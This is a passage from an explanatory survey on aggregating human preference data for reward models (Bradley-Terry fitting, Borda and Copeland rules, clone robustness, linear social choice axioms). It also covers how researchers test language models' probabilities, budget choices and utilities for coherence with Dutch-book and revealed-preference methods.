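To apply Harsanyi's theorem, a developer needs each person's utilities over lotteries and a weight for each person. Standard comparison data contain neither. Even if we treat each annotator's own Bradley-Terry scores as utilities and give everyone equal weight, pooled comparisons don't reveal the average utility. Suppose two annotators put A two points above B, and a third puts it eight points below. Together they pick A 59% of the time, the same rate as a group in which everyone puts A 0.35 points above B. Yet on average, B is 1.3 points better in the first group, while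 A is better in the second.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this problem arises whenever the curve from score differences to choice probabilities is not a straight line. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the problem has no general solution. For any fitting method and any size of error, there are two annotators whose average scores the method gets wrong by more than that amount, even with unlimited comparisons.

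Asking each annotator more than once helps here too. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. A developer with that information could also aim for something other than the highest sum of utilities. If one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, their average utilities are equal, but the first has the higher product of utilities.

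There are also worst-case bounds on how much the missing information can reduce average utility. In Halpern and colleagues' setting, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number η measures how reliably annotators pick the response they prefer. Always giving the response with the highest Bradley-Terry score can fall short of the best achievable average by a factor that grows at least in proportion to η. Munos and colleagues' Nash learning keeps the factor to about η/2 when η is large, and no method that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a smaller factor. The worst-case factor grows with annotator reliability because more reliable choices carry less information about how strongly annotators feel.

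Such worst cases may be uncommon. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) shows that RLHF can come close to the best average when the responses in the training data follow the same distribution as the starting model's outputs. If the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless they differ greatly.

### Why Bradley-Terry scores follow the Borda count

Munos and colleagues proved that if the model can give every response any score, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores reproduce each response's average win rate. Otherwise, raising or lowering some score would improve the fit. A response with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate against any given opponent, so the scores rank responses by their average win rates. In an election, this ranking method is called the *Borda count*. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to her first choice,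 one to her second and none to her last.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, show how the Borda count can depart from the majority. Five people rank three colours. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If every pair is equally common in the data, the results are:

| Colour | Borda points | Average win rate | Bradley-Terry score |
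|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 70% | 1.55 |
| Blue | 6 | 60% | 1.24 |
| Green | 2 | 20% | 0 |

Most people like blue best, but red gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, although only 40% do. Blue scores lower because two people rank it last, whereas nobody ranks red below second. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. This can produce sensible compromises, but critics of the Borda count object that it gives bland options an advantage over distinctive ones.

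Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Adding green, which nobody ranks first, reverses the order of red and blue, so this way of fitting scores violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. It does respect unanimity when each annotator's preferences are transitive. If everyone prefers A to B, then anyone who prefers B to some other response also prefers A to it, so A has the higher average win rate.

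Training a policy can greatly magnify a small lead in reward. At the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, each response's probability is proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. With β = 0.05, red's lead of 0.3 points multiplies the starting model's odds of red over blue by more than 400.

### When standard training respects majorities

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proposes an axiom called *pairwise majority consistency*. If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can represent it, the learned scores must produce that ranking. For the colours, that ranking is blue, red, green. Bradley-Terry fitting doesn't produce it, so it violates the axiom. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, the axiom requires nothing.

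Xiao and colleagues prove that standard training satisfies the axiom if exactly one person labels each pair of responses. Each response then wins or loses each comparison outright, so its average win rate depends only on how many others it beats. They suggest this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice, since developers rarely pay for several labels per pair.

However, a "majority" in this theorem is a single label. If 60% of people prefer blue to red, a randomly chosen annotator has a 40% chance of picking red, in which case the fit treats red as the majority's choice. Unanimity can also fail under these conditions. If the labels for three pairs form a cycle, the best-fitting scores are equal, even though the labels for each pair all agree.

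When several people have labelled each pair, the developer can fit the model to the majority's choice on each pair. The scores then follow the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. Blue beats two colours, red beats one and green beats none. Xiao and colleagues prove that this method satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency if the model can score every response freely.

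It is debatable whether majorities should decide. Xiao and colleagues themselves object that a policy that always gives the response 60% of people prefer ignores the other 40%. They suggest giving the two responses 60% and 40% of the time. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, point out that with two opposed camps, the axiom completely reverses the required ranking when one camp grows from just under half to just over half. A compromise that shifts gradually with the size of the camps might be better.

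### Near-copies of the same response

Language models often give the same answer in many wordings, so a dataset may contain some answers far more often than others. Procaccia and colleagues therefore propose *robustness to approximate clones*. If a developer adds a response very similar to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same score, and the other scores should hardly change.

Standard fitting violates this axiom. In the earlier cycle, making C twice as common put B 0.34 points above A, although nobody's preferences had changed. Nash learning ignores exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still affect it, however close they are.

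Procaccia and colleagues solve the problem by giving less weight to responses that are similar to others in the data. They represent each response as a point in a space of possible responses and weight it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response, placed at (0.9, 1), gives the copy a weight of 0.395 and cuts the original's to 0.025, while the other two weights fall only to 0.34 and 0.24. The closer the copy is to the original, the less the other two weights change.

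To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and play three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard fitting, answers about romance scored highest on average, but adding near-copies to the data moved answers about art to the top. With the weights, adding the near-copies barely changed the averages. The researchers designed the case to show the problem, and they don't claim to know how common it is. The weights also depend on how the developer measures similarity, so someone still has to decide which responses count as near-copies.

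### How a linear reward can overrule everyone

Real reward models can't score each response independently, because they have to generalise to new responses. They compute scores from features that many responses share. The simplest kind, a linear reward, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. This limits which rankings are possible. For instance, if three responses lie on a line in feature space, a linear reward can rank them in only two of the six possible orders, apart from ties.

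Ge and colleagues study such rewards under the name *linear social choice*, where each annotator also judges by fixed weights of her own. They prove that fitting a linear reward can violate unanimity. To see how, suppose responses differ in detail and humour. Two thirds of annotators value both equally, and the rest care only about having less detail:

| Response | Detail | Humour | Value to two thirds | Value to one third |
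|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The larger group ranks A above B above C, and the smaller group has the reverse order. Since every comparison splits two to one, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are equally spaced. A has one more unit of detail than B and the same humour, while B has one more unit of both than C. Equal spacing therefore requires a weight of 0 for humour, and the best-fitting weight for detail is about 0.47.

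Suppose we now add a near-copy of each response. The new comparisons mostly repeat the old ones, so the weights barely change. The copy of C has 0.01 less detail than C and 0.02 more humour. Both groups value the copy 0.01 more than C, so everyone prefers it. But the model gives it a lower score, because the score reflects only the loss of detail.

Ge and colleagues' theorem shows that the Bradley-Terry penalty and a broad class of other convex penalties can all violate pairwise majority consistency as well. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) corrects a wrong value in the proof, but the theorem still holds. Taking a majority vote on each pair first does not help either, because any linear method that uses only the majority's choices must sometimes violate unanimity.

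Ge and colleagues offer a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top down. Of the responses that a linear reward could put in the next place without contradicting a unanimous preference, it picks the one with the most majority wins. The rule relies on each annotator's own ranking being linear.

### The same mistake with one annotator

Hollender and Kraiczy show why such reversals happen with an example that has only one annotator. Each response is a pair of numbers (x, y). With values chosen here for illustration, the annotator judges it by 0.1x + y, and the squares of the model's two weights must add up to 1:

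| Response | Position | Value to the annotator | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 |
| C | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.009 | −0.01 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The annotator prefers A to C and C to B. Her own weights, scaled to the required length, would reproduce this ranking with a total penalty of 1.98. Weights of (1, 0) lower the total to 1.32. They put A far ahead, which makes the model much more confident about the two comparisons that involve A. They also put C just below B, but this adds less than 0.01 to the penalty for that comparison. The exact optimum is very close to these weights and also ranks C below B.

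Comparisons between responses that are far apart use up most of the limit on the weights. When annotators disagree, their disagreement keeps the scores small without an explicit limit, because a large gap between two scores incurs a heavy penalty for every annotator who prefers the lower-scoring response.

### Richer models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible models, including polynomial rewards of any fixed degree. For degree d, their example has d(d + 1) + 2 responses and two groups of annotators who disagree about every pair except one. The best-fitting polynomial gets that pair wrong. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the parameters, and conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and transformers.

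These proofs fix the model first and then choose responses for which it violates unanimity. If the responses are fixed instead, a large enough model can score each one independently, and unanimity then holds as it does for the Borda count. For a polynomial of degree 10, a counterexample already requires 112 carefully placed responses. The theorems therefore show that no fixed model size guarantees unanimity, but they don't show that large reward models often violate it.

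Better data can restore unanimity for linear rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each comparison as an arrow from one response to the other in the space of features. If the arrows have the same length and point evenly in all directions, the best-fitting linear reward respects every unanimous preference, even between responses outside the data. This is because each annotator's penalty then depends only on the overall size of the model's weights and how closely their direction matches hers. If the model violated a unanimous preference, turning its weights closer to every annotator's would reduce every penalty, so the model could not have been the best fit.

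Evenly spread directions are not enough unless the differences also have equal lengths, and pairwise majority consistency can fail even when both conditions hold. A developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before fitting the model. Covering all directions evenly is much harder when responses have hundreds of features, and may require reweighting the data or collecting more.

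Nasipuri and colleagues instead take the data as they are. Their algorithm adds a separate adjustment to each response's linear score, and looks for small adjustments that make the scores satisfy the axioms. If majority preferences form a cycle, it drops enough of them to break the cycle but keeps all unanimous preferences. The adjustments don't help score new responses, so the algorithm also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong.

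They tested the linear part alone on 500 questions from a dataset in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements:

| Preferences reversed | New algorithm | Linear Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0.44% | 2.24% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 1.72% | 22.71% |
| All | 1.39% | 17.51% |

Standard fitting did reverse unanimous preferences in real data, but only rarely. Most of the new algorithm's improvement was on majority preferences. These percentages describe how well the models fit the rankings they learned from. With 768 weights for 2,000 statements, a close fit doesn't guarantee that the new algorithm will do better on statements it has not seen.

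### Do axioms for elections suit reward models?

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) gives several reasons why voting axioms may transfer poorly. An election has fixed candidates and voters, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks every candidate. Annotators see only a few of the countless possible responses, and they may not be representative of the people who will use the policy. A reward model also has to score responses that nobody has judged, whereas an election needs a winner. Some axioms, such as the requirement that a rule never produce a tie, then serve no purpose. Others have to cover unseen responses and people, and to allow for differences too small to matter.

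Rewording an axiom can change its meaning. In Dai and Fleisig's version of a majority axiom, A must score higher than B if people's own scores for A are higher on average. In the earlier example, two annotators put A two points above B and the third puts it eight points below, so this version requires B to win even though the majority prefers A. As that example showed, we can't tell from pooled comparisons when the reworded axiom applies.

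Dai and Fleisig also warn against concluding from Arrow's theorem that public input is hopeless, because the decision determines which axioms are desirable. Unanimity is hard to object to, but it almost never applies with thousands of annotators.

Hollender and Kraiczy propose treating written principles as the voters instead, an idea that comes from Constitutional AI, where a written list of principles guides the comparisons. If the principles are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, unanimity requires that a response better than another on all three also score higher. With so few voters, such cases should be common, and a reward model that gets them wrong is clearly at fault.

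Majority rule is less appealing for principles than for people, because a response that is slightly more helpful and slightly more honest would beat one that is far less harmful. Someone also has to choose the principles and settle conflicts between them. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is made by combining people's preferences, so the same problem of disagreement arises when people write it.

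## How are coherence axioms tested on AI models, and how well do models satisfy them?

When a language model replaces annotators in judging responses against a written constitution, its comparisons become the preference data. Language models also state probabilities, recommend purchases and choose actions for users. Researchers can test all of these judgments for coherence.

### Why finite data need their own tests

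Savage's postulates apply to preferences over every possible act, but a tester sees only a finite number of answers. Finite data cannot refute some axioms, such as continuity, when those axioms are taken on their own. Checking a few options at a time can also miss a long cycle or a conflict like the one about the five runners.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using three theorems that avoid both problems. Each gives a condition that a finite set of answers satisfies if and only if some probabilities, some utility function, or some combination of the two fits those answers. A tester can generate the questions automatically and check the condition by computer, without knowing the right answers or paying anyone to label them.

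### Stated probabilities

De Finetti's theorem applies to any finite list of events whose logical relations the tester knows. The probabilities a model outputs for these events are consistent with some probability distribution if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against the model, meaning a set of bets at those probabilities that guarantees the model a loss.

Suppose a model gives 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain. A bettor sells it half a unit of each bet. The model pays 0.3 for each and gets back 0.5 in total whatever the weather, so it loses 0.1 per unit staked. Andrews measures incoherence by the largest loss that a bettor can guarantee:

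$$L(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \ \min_{\omega} \ \sum_i b_i\,[\,1_{E_i}(\omega) - p_i\,]$$

Here p_i is the model's probability for event E_i, and b_i is the bettor's stake on it, which is negative when the bettor bets against the event. The term 1_{E_i}(ω) is 1 if the event occurs in outcome ω and 0 otherwise. The bettor chooses the stakes that maximize the worst-case profit, and a computer can find these stakes quickly.

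The cap on total stakes is necessary because a bettor could otherwise double the profit by doubling every stake. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) sets no cap, so it records only whether a Dutch book exists. It checks for one in a model's probabilities for two descriptions of the same event, for events nested inside one another, and for an event and its opposite.

L(p) is also the distance from p to the nearest coherent probabilities. In the rain example, changing both probabilities by 0.1 makes them coherent, and no smaller change would do. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) explains why the two measures always agree and gives an example in which a real model assigned a 40% chance to a stock's return falling in one range, 38.33% to the neighbouring range, and 81.67% to either of them. The probabilities for the two separate ranges add up to 78.33%. A bettor who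 buys a bet on each range and sells a bet on the combined range, with a third of a unit on each bet, makes about 0.011 units whatever happens.

A model can also lose money through bets made at different times. Suppose it now gives rain on Saturday a 60% chance, but the forecasts it would make after seeing tomorrow's weather average 50%. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that if the current forecast and the average later forecast differ by D, a bettor can take up to D/(1 + D) of the model's initial wealth. Here D is 0.1, so the model can lose up to about 9% of its initial wealth.

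### Choices from budgets

Afriat's theorem applies to an agent who spends a budget on goods at given prices. Suppose a model does the shopping in two weeks, with €10 each time:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an apple | €2 | €1 |
| Price of a banana | €1 | €2 |
| Basket chosen | 4 apples, 2 bananas | 2 apples, 4 bananas |
| Cost of the other week's basket | €8 | €8 |

In week 1, the model could have bought the week 2 basket and had €2 left for more fruit, so its choice reveals a strict preference for the week 1 basket. Its week 2 choice reveals the opposite preference.

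These choices violate the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*. Under this axiom, if a chain of choices reveals that basket A is at least as good as basket B, then A must have cost at least the whole budget when the agent chose B. Afriat proved that choices satisfy the axiom if and only if they maximise some utility function that is continuous, rises with the amount of each good, and increases by no more with each extra unit than with the one before. A finite set of choices therefore cannot refute any of these three properties separately.

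The *critical cost efficiency index* measures the size of a violation. We count a basket as rejected only if it cost at most a fraction e of the budget, and lower e until the contradiction disappears. Each rejected basket here cost 80% of the budget, so the index is 0.8 and Andrews's penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Dembo and colleagues likewise calculated how far their subjects' budgets would have to shrink.

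The index can equal 1 despite a violation if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random rules this out with probability 1, provided the model makes each choice independently and spends its whole budget.

### Beliefs and preferences together

A model might have coherent probabilities and a consistent ranking of goods, yet fail to combine them. Echenique and Saito's theorem covers this case. The goods are now payments that depend on an uncertain state, such as the weather:

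| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | €2 | €20 |
| Price of €1 if it rains | €0.40 | €0.20 |
| Price of €1 if it stays dry | €0.20 | €0.40 |
| Payments bought | €4 if rain, €2 if dry | €20 if rain, €40 if dry |

The choices pass Afriat's test because the second set of payments was far too expensive for the first budget. But suppose the model never values an extra euro more than the one before. Its first choice, to buy more money for rain than for dry weather when rain money costs twice as much, then makes sense only if it considers rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. Its second choice makes sense only if it considers dry weather at least twice as likely as rain, so no single belief fits both choices.

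In general, the tester forms pairs of a larger and a smaller payment from the model's choices. Each state must appear as often among the larger payments as among the smaller ones, and so must each choice. The product of the larger payments' prices must then be no greater than the product of the smaller payments' prices. The balance makes the agent's probabilities and the sizes of the budgets cancel out, leaving only the rule that extra money is worth no more than the money before it. In the example, the products are 0.40 × 0.40 and 0.20 × 0.20, so the model fails.

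Echenique and Saito proved that choices satisfy this condition if and only if they maximise expected utility for some positive probabilities and some utility function of this kind. To measure a violation, Andrews counts a payment as larger only if it is still larger when multiplied by a fraction e. The larger payments in the example are twice the smaller ones, so the contradiction disappears at e = 0.5, and the penalty is 0.5.

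The condition excludes ambiguity aversion and state-dependent utility, which some people consider reasonable. Andrews points to weaker tests that allow for them.

### What a pass proves

Each condition is both necessary and sufficient, so if a model's answers pass, no further test of those answers could show that they violate that standard of rationality. The model could still fail on new questions. In de Finetti's test, adding events can raise the measured loss but never lower it.

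Coherent answers can also be wrong or dangerous. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Similarly, a model with a terrible goal can pass all three tests by pursuing it consistently.

### Turning a violation into a training penalty

Each measure is zero when the answers are coherent and grows with the violation, so a developer can add it to the quantity that training reduces:

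$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{violation}$$

The weight λ determines how much coherence counts. Andrews suggests using a second model to search for questions that reveal large violations, and including several wordings of each question so that inconsistency between them counts too.

Andrews ran no training experiments, but Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained models with a Dutch-book penalty. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The penalty applied to the model's probabilities for a statement and its negation, and for the same statement in two question formats, one Russian and one English. At first, two of the four runs went wrong. Models avoided Dutch books either by giving 50% to everything or by giving extreme answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

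Dragonevskiy then added an *anchor*, a further penalty for inaccurate probabilities on statements with known answers. The figures below are guaranteed losses per unit staked, with the median for negations and the mean for question formats:

| Training | Statement and negation | Two question formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and anchor | 0.118 | 0.137 |
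| Facts, anchor and betting penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Training on facts alone made the model slightly less coherent. The anchor explains part of the improvement on negations, but only the betting penalty made answers agree better across formats. Accuracy on new facts was 85% with the anchor and the betting penalty, and 83% with training on facts alone. Eight of the ten runs stayed stable.

The method was less reliable on a version with 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs got only 51% of facts right. That model was also nearly certain about almost everything before training, so part of its apparent coherence came from overconfidence.

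No one seems to have trained a model with the penalties based on Afriat's theorem or on Echenique and Saito's theorem. In August 2026, Andrews knew of no study that had even applied Echenique and Saito's condition to a language model's choices.

### How coherent are models' probabilities?

In 2025, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper constructed Dutch books and money pumps against language models. As Andrews describes, they exploited the models' incoherent probabilities and cyclic preferences, and proposed correcting the answers afterwards instead of retraining the models.

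Andrews and Sarkar measured how large the losses can get. They showed 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, the past returns of unnamed stocks on 100 occasions. In 14 separate questions, each model gave the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range or combination of ranges. The average guaranteed loss ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

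In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on a harder task. In one type of question, a model has to estimate how likely a news report is to be true from its source's track record, without knowing whether the source is careful or careless. Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that the source is careful, and considers the report 90% likely to be true if so and 40% likely otherwise. To be coherent, it must then give the report a 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75% chance of being true. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct estimate for the report with the calculated one.

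The table gives the differences in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. The persistent gap is an estimate of the difference that would remain after averaging over different wordings. Potash calculated it differently and from fewer questions, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
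| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap for different reasons. Much of GLM's gap comes from answers that change with the wording, so averaging its answers over several wordings would reduce it. Gemini's judgments conflict however the question is worded. For Grok and GLM, the gap that persists across wordings is small enough relative to its uncertainty that it could be zero.

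On simple artificial problems that stated every probability, all the models were nearly coherent. They were less coherent on claims that combined several linked facts. Some models' answers conflicted even when the question stated every number, and the largest conflicts appeared when it gave the evidence only in words such as "usually". Within each model, larger conflicts were associated with larger errors, so a user who doesn't know the right answer can treat conflicting answers as a warning. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence.

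### Do models have a consistent utility function?

The most influential claim about models' preferences is that models form increasingly coherent values as they become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues made this claim in *Utility Engineering* (2025), after repeatedly having language models choose between two outcomes and looking for a utility function that fitted the choices.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The outcomes concerned religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. But the paper still reports a gap between these utilities and how the models behave.

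A function can predict most choices and still miss a systematic inconsistency. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three worse and three better versions of each. Each outcome and its six variations formed a seven-step ladder, and 100 ladders remained after checks by people and by another model. They compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model prefers an outcome to an unrelated one, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the unrelated one, so the win rate should never fall from one step to the next better one.

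On average, only 59.5% of the win-rate curves met this condition, with results for 16 model configurations ranging from 10% to 80%. The models knew which steps were better: in direct comparisons between two steps of a ladder, they picked the better one 97% of the time. Neither did coherence grow steadily with size. Among three versions of GPT-5.4, the middle-sized one did best:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
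|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

A single small dip makes a curve fail this measure, even if the curve rises overall, as most did. But a curve passes if it stays flat, for instance because the model rejects every version of an outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80%, but its average win rate hardly changed along the ladders. Reasoning may raise the score partly by making choices more one-sided. In all three GPT-5.4 models, it raised the share of passing curves but lowered the share with a clear upward trend.

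In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested the consistency of models' answers about amounts of money instead of their choices. They gave six models a description of a user's preferences and asked what the user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model answers that the user would pay up to $400 for a direct flight and $340 for one with a stop. If both cost $300, the model should also answer that the direct flight's price could rise by $60 before the user became indifferent between them.

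Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions of these two types, 15 times each, and looked for the single value per item that best fitted the average answers. No model's answers fitted one set of values throughout. Typical errors were 2% to 6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotel rooms. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two types of question clearly favoured opposite offers. An assistant's choice between two offers could therefore depend on how its developer phrased the question.

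Ford and colleagues assumed that each extra dollar paid reduces the user's utility by the same amount, so a strict budget could explain some of the mismatch. People's stated willingness to pay also depends on framing, and the study collected no human answers, so we don't know whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for.

### Gambles and decisions

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms separately on several families of open models. The models had to answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent":

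| Axiom | What a model had to do | What complicates the result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Give the same answer when two options swap places | A model with a preferential gap can answer "Indifferent" |
| Transitivity | Avoid cycles among three options | Only short cycles count |
| Continuity | Switch once between $20 for certain and a gamble on $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rises | A single switch follows from independence, not continuity |
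| Independence | Keep its ranking of two lotteries after mixing both with a third | The prompt tells the model to maximise money |

Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often in every family. The prompts for continuity and independence gave the model its goal, so these results mostly show that reasoning helps with calculation. They don't show whether a model following its own preferences would choose as Allais's subjects did.

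Most of the models also nearly always preferred an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls to one with an unknown mixture. Tak and colleagues call this ambiguity aversion, but red was the winning colour in every example they give. A model that expected few red balls in the unknown urn would make the same choice while maximising expected utility. Ellsberg avoided this problem by asking about two bets on the same urn.

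Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, examined how models combine beliefs with stakes. They first asked six small models for a probability, such as the chance that a student would drop out. In a new conversation, they added the costs of mistakes and asked for a decision. If unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, a model should intervene whenever it puts the risk at

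$$\frac{100}{100 + 1000} \approx 9.1\%$$

or more. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Mentioning the costs also shifted their probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation, although the evidence was the same. Step-by-step reasoning cut contradictory decisions to between 5% and 8% in three of the larger models.

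Yamin and colleagues then trained the models, without a coherence penalty, on examples that paired each model's own earlier probability with the decision it implied. After training with step-by-step examples, those three models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of decisions when the costs came in a familiar form. The training carried over well to new subjects, but less well to new ways of describing the costs. After training on short answers, the models still got 16% to 43% of decisions wrong when a whole class of descriptions was new, so they had learned partly to recognise formats as well as to weigh costs.

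### Why the results disagree

Prompt wording can make the same model look coherent or incoherent. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt, the guaranteed loss almost disappeared. When they asked the questions separately, adding an irrelevant note, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", increased the loss, in some cases tenfold. Random variation did not cause these differences, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs.

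Dragonevskiy gives a reason to expect such effects in models trained to imitate text. Suppose two equally prolific authors disagree about a claim. The one who believes it writes 90% of the formal texts about it, and the other writes 90% of the informal ones. A perfect imitator will assert the claim 90% of the time in a formal context and 10% of the time in an informal one. A bettor who can choose the style of the question can buy a $1 bet on the claim for 10 cents and sell it for 90. More data would not remove the inconsistency, because the imitator already predicts the texts correctly.

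*Assigned roles* make it unclear whether a test measures the coherence of the model or of the role it is playing. Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, since it may choose differently as a cautious investor than as a gambler. The role can also affect coherence. Andrews cites 2025 work by Wen in which models told to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert chose less consistently from budgets. In Tak and colleagues' experiments, a prompt to imagine mild fear stopped the models from gambling altogether.

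*Forced choice* hides preferential gaps, which affects how we should read Ajayi and colleagues' result. A model with a gap between A and B can pick A over B and then B over a slightly improved A without violating transitivity, because neither choice expresses a preference. The models were most coherent about saving lives and species, and least coherent about religion and personal freedom, where gaps seem more likely. Ajayi and colleagues suggest instead that the models reproduce disagreements in their training data. They also point out that the models chose decisively, with win rates near 0% or 100%. But they used the setting with the least randomness, at which a model tends to repeat even an arbitrary choice.

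Studies also use the word "completeness" for different tests. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), it measures how likely a model is to answer with one of the options offered. A model that always picks the first option would pass that test perfectly but fail Tak and colleagues' test.

The *power* of a test, its ability to detect violations, depends on which questions it includes. In a 2023 study, GPT-3.5 achieved an average efficiency index above 0.997 on budgets for risk, time, social preferences and food, and was more consistent than people. But each problem had only two goods, and there were few budgets, so the model had few opportunities to contradict itself. The pairs of outcomes used to fit utilities are often far apart in value, whereas the steps of Ajayi and colleagues' ladders are close together, so a model can be consistent on those pairs and still do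 badly on the ladders.

Random variation in a model's answers can make real inconsistency harder to detect, as well as make a consistent model look inconsistent. In Ford and colleagues' study, Qwen 3.6 had the largest errors for hotel rooms but statistically significant violations in only four of nine groups of questions, while the other five models had them in all nine. Qwen's answers probably varied so much between runs that 15 runs were too few to rule out chance.

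Whether a model counts as transitive also depends on how much error the test tolerates. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) looks for a single ranking of seven moral principles that agrees with a model's choices. Its lenient standard requires the model to follow the ranking at least half the time on every pair, and its strict standard requires at least 90%. A model that follows a ranking 70% of the time on every pair would count as transitive by the lenient standard but not by the strict one.

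## Should coherence be imposed on learned preferences at all?

When someone's choices follow a ranking only 70% of the time, the other 30% may be mistakes, or the ranking may not reflect what she wants. Developers who impose coherence on a learned preference model treat those other choices as mistakes. This is easier to defend if people who see their own inconsistencies agree that they made a mistake.

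### Do people want to satisfy the axioms?

Savage himself gave the popular, inconsistent answers when he first saw Allais's problem. He then changed one and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Economists rarely get such a statement from the people they study. As Kirby Nielsen told Caltech, they normally infer that a shopper who picks apples over oranges prefers apples, so telling her that she really likes oranges more sounds absurd.

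Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people judge their own choices. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates, first saw six axioms as rules about coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. If a subject accepted transitivity and picked A over B and B over C, the rule would pick A over C for her, and she could be paid based on that pick. The subjects then faced 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because people often violate the axioms in them. Finally, each subject saw her violations next to the rules she had accepted. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither.

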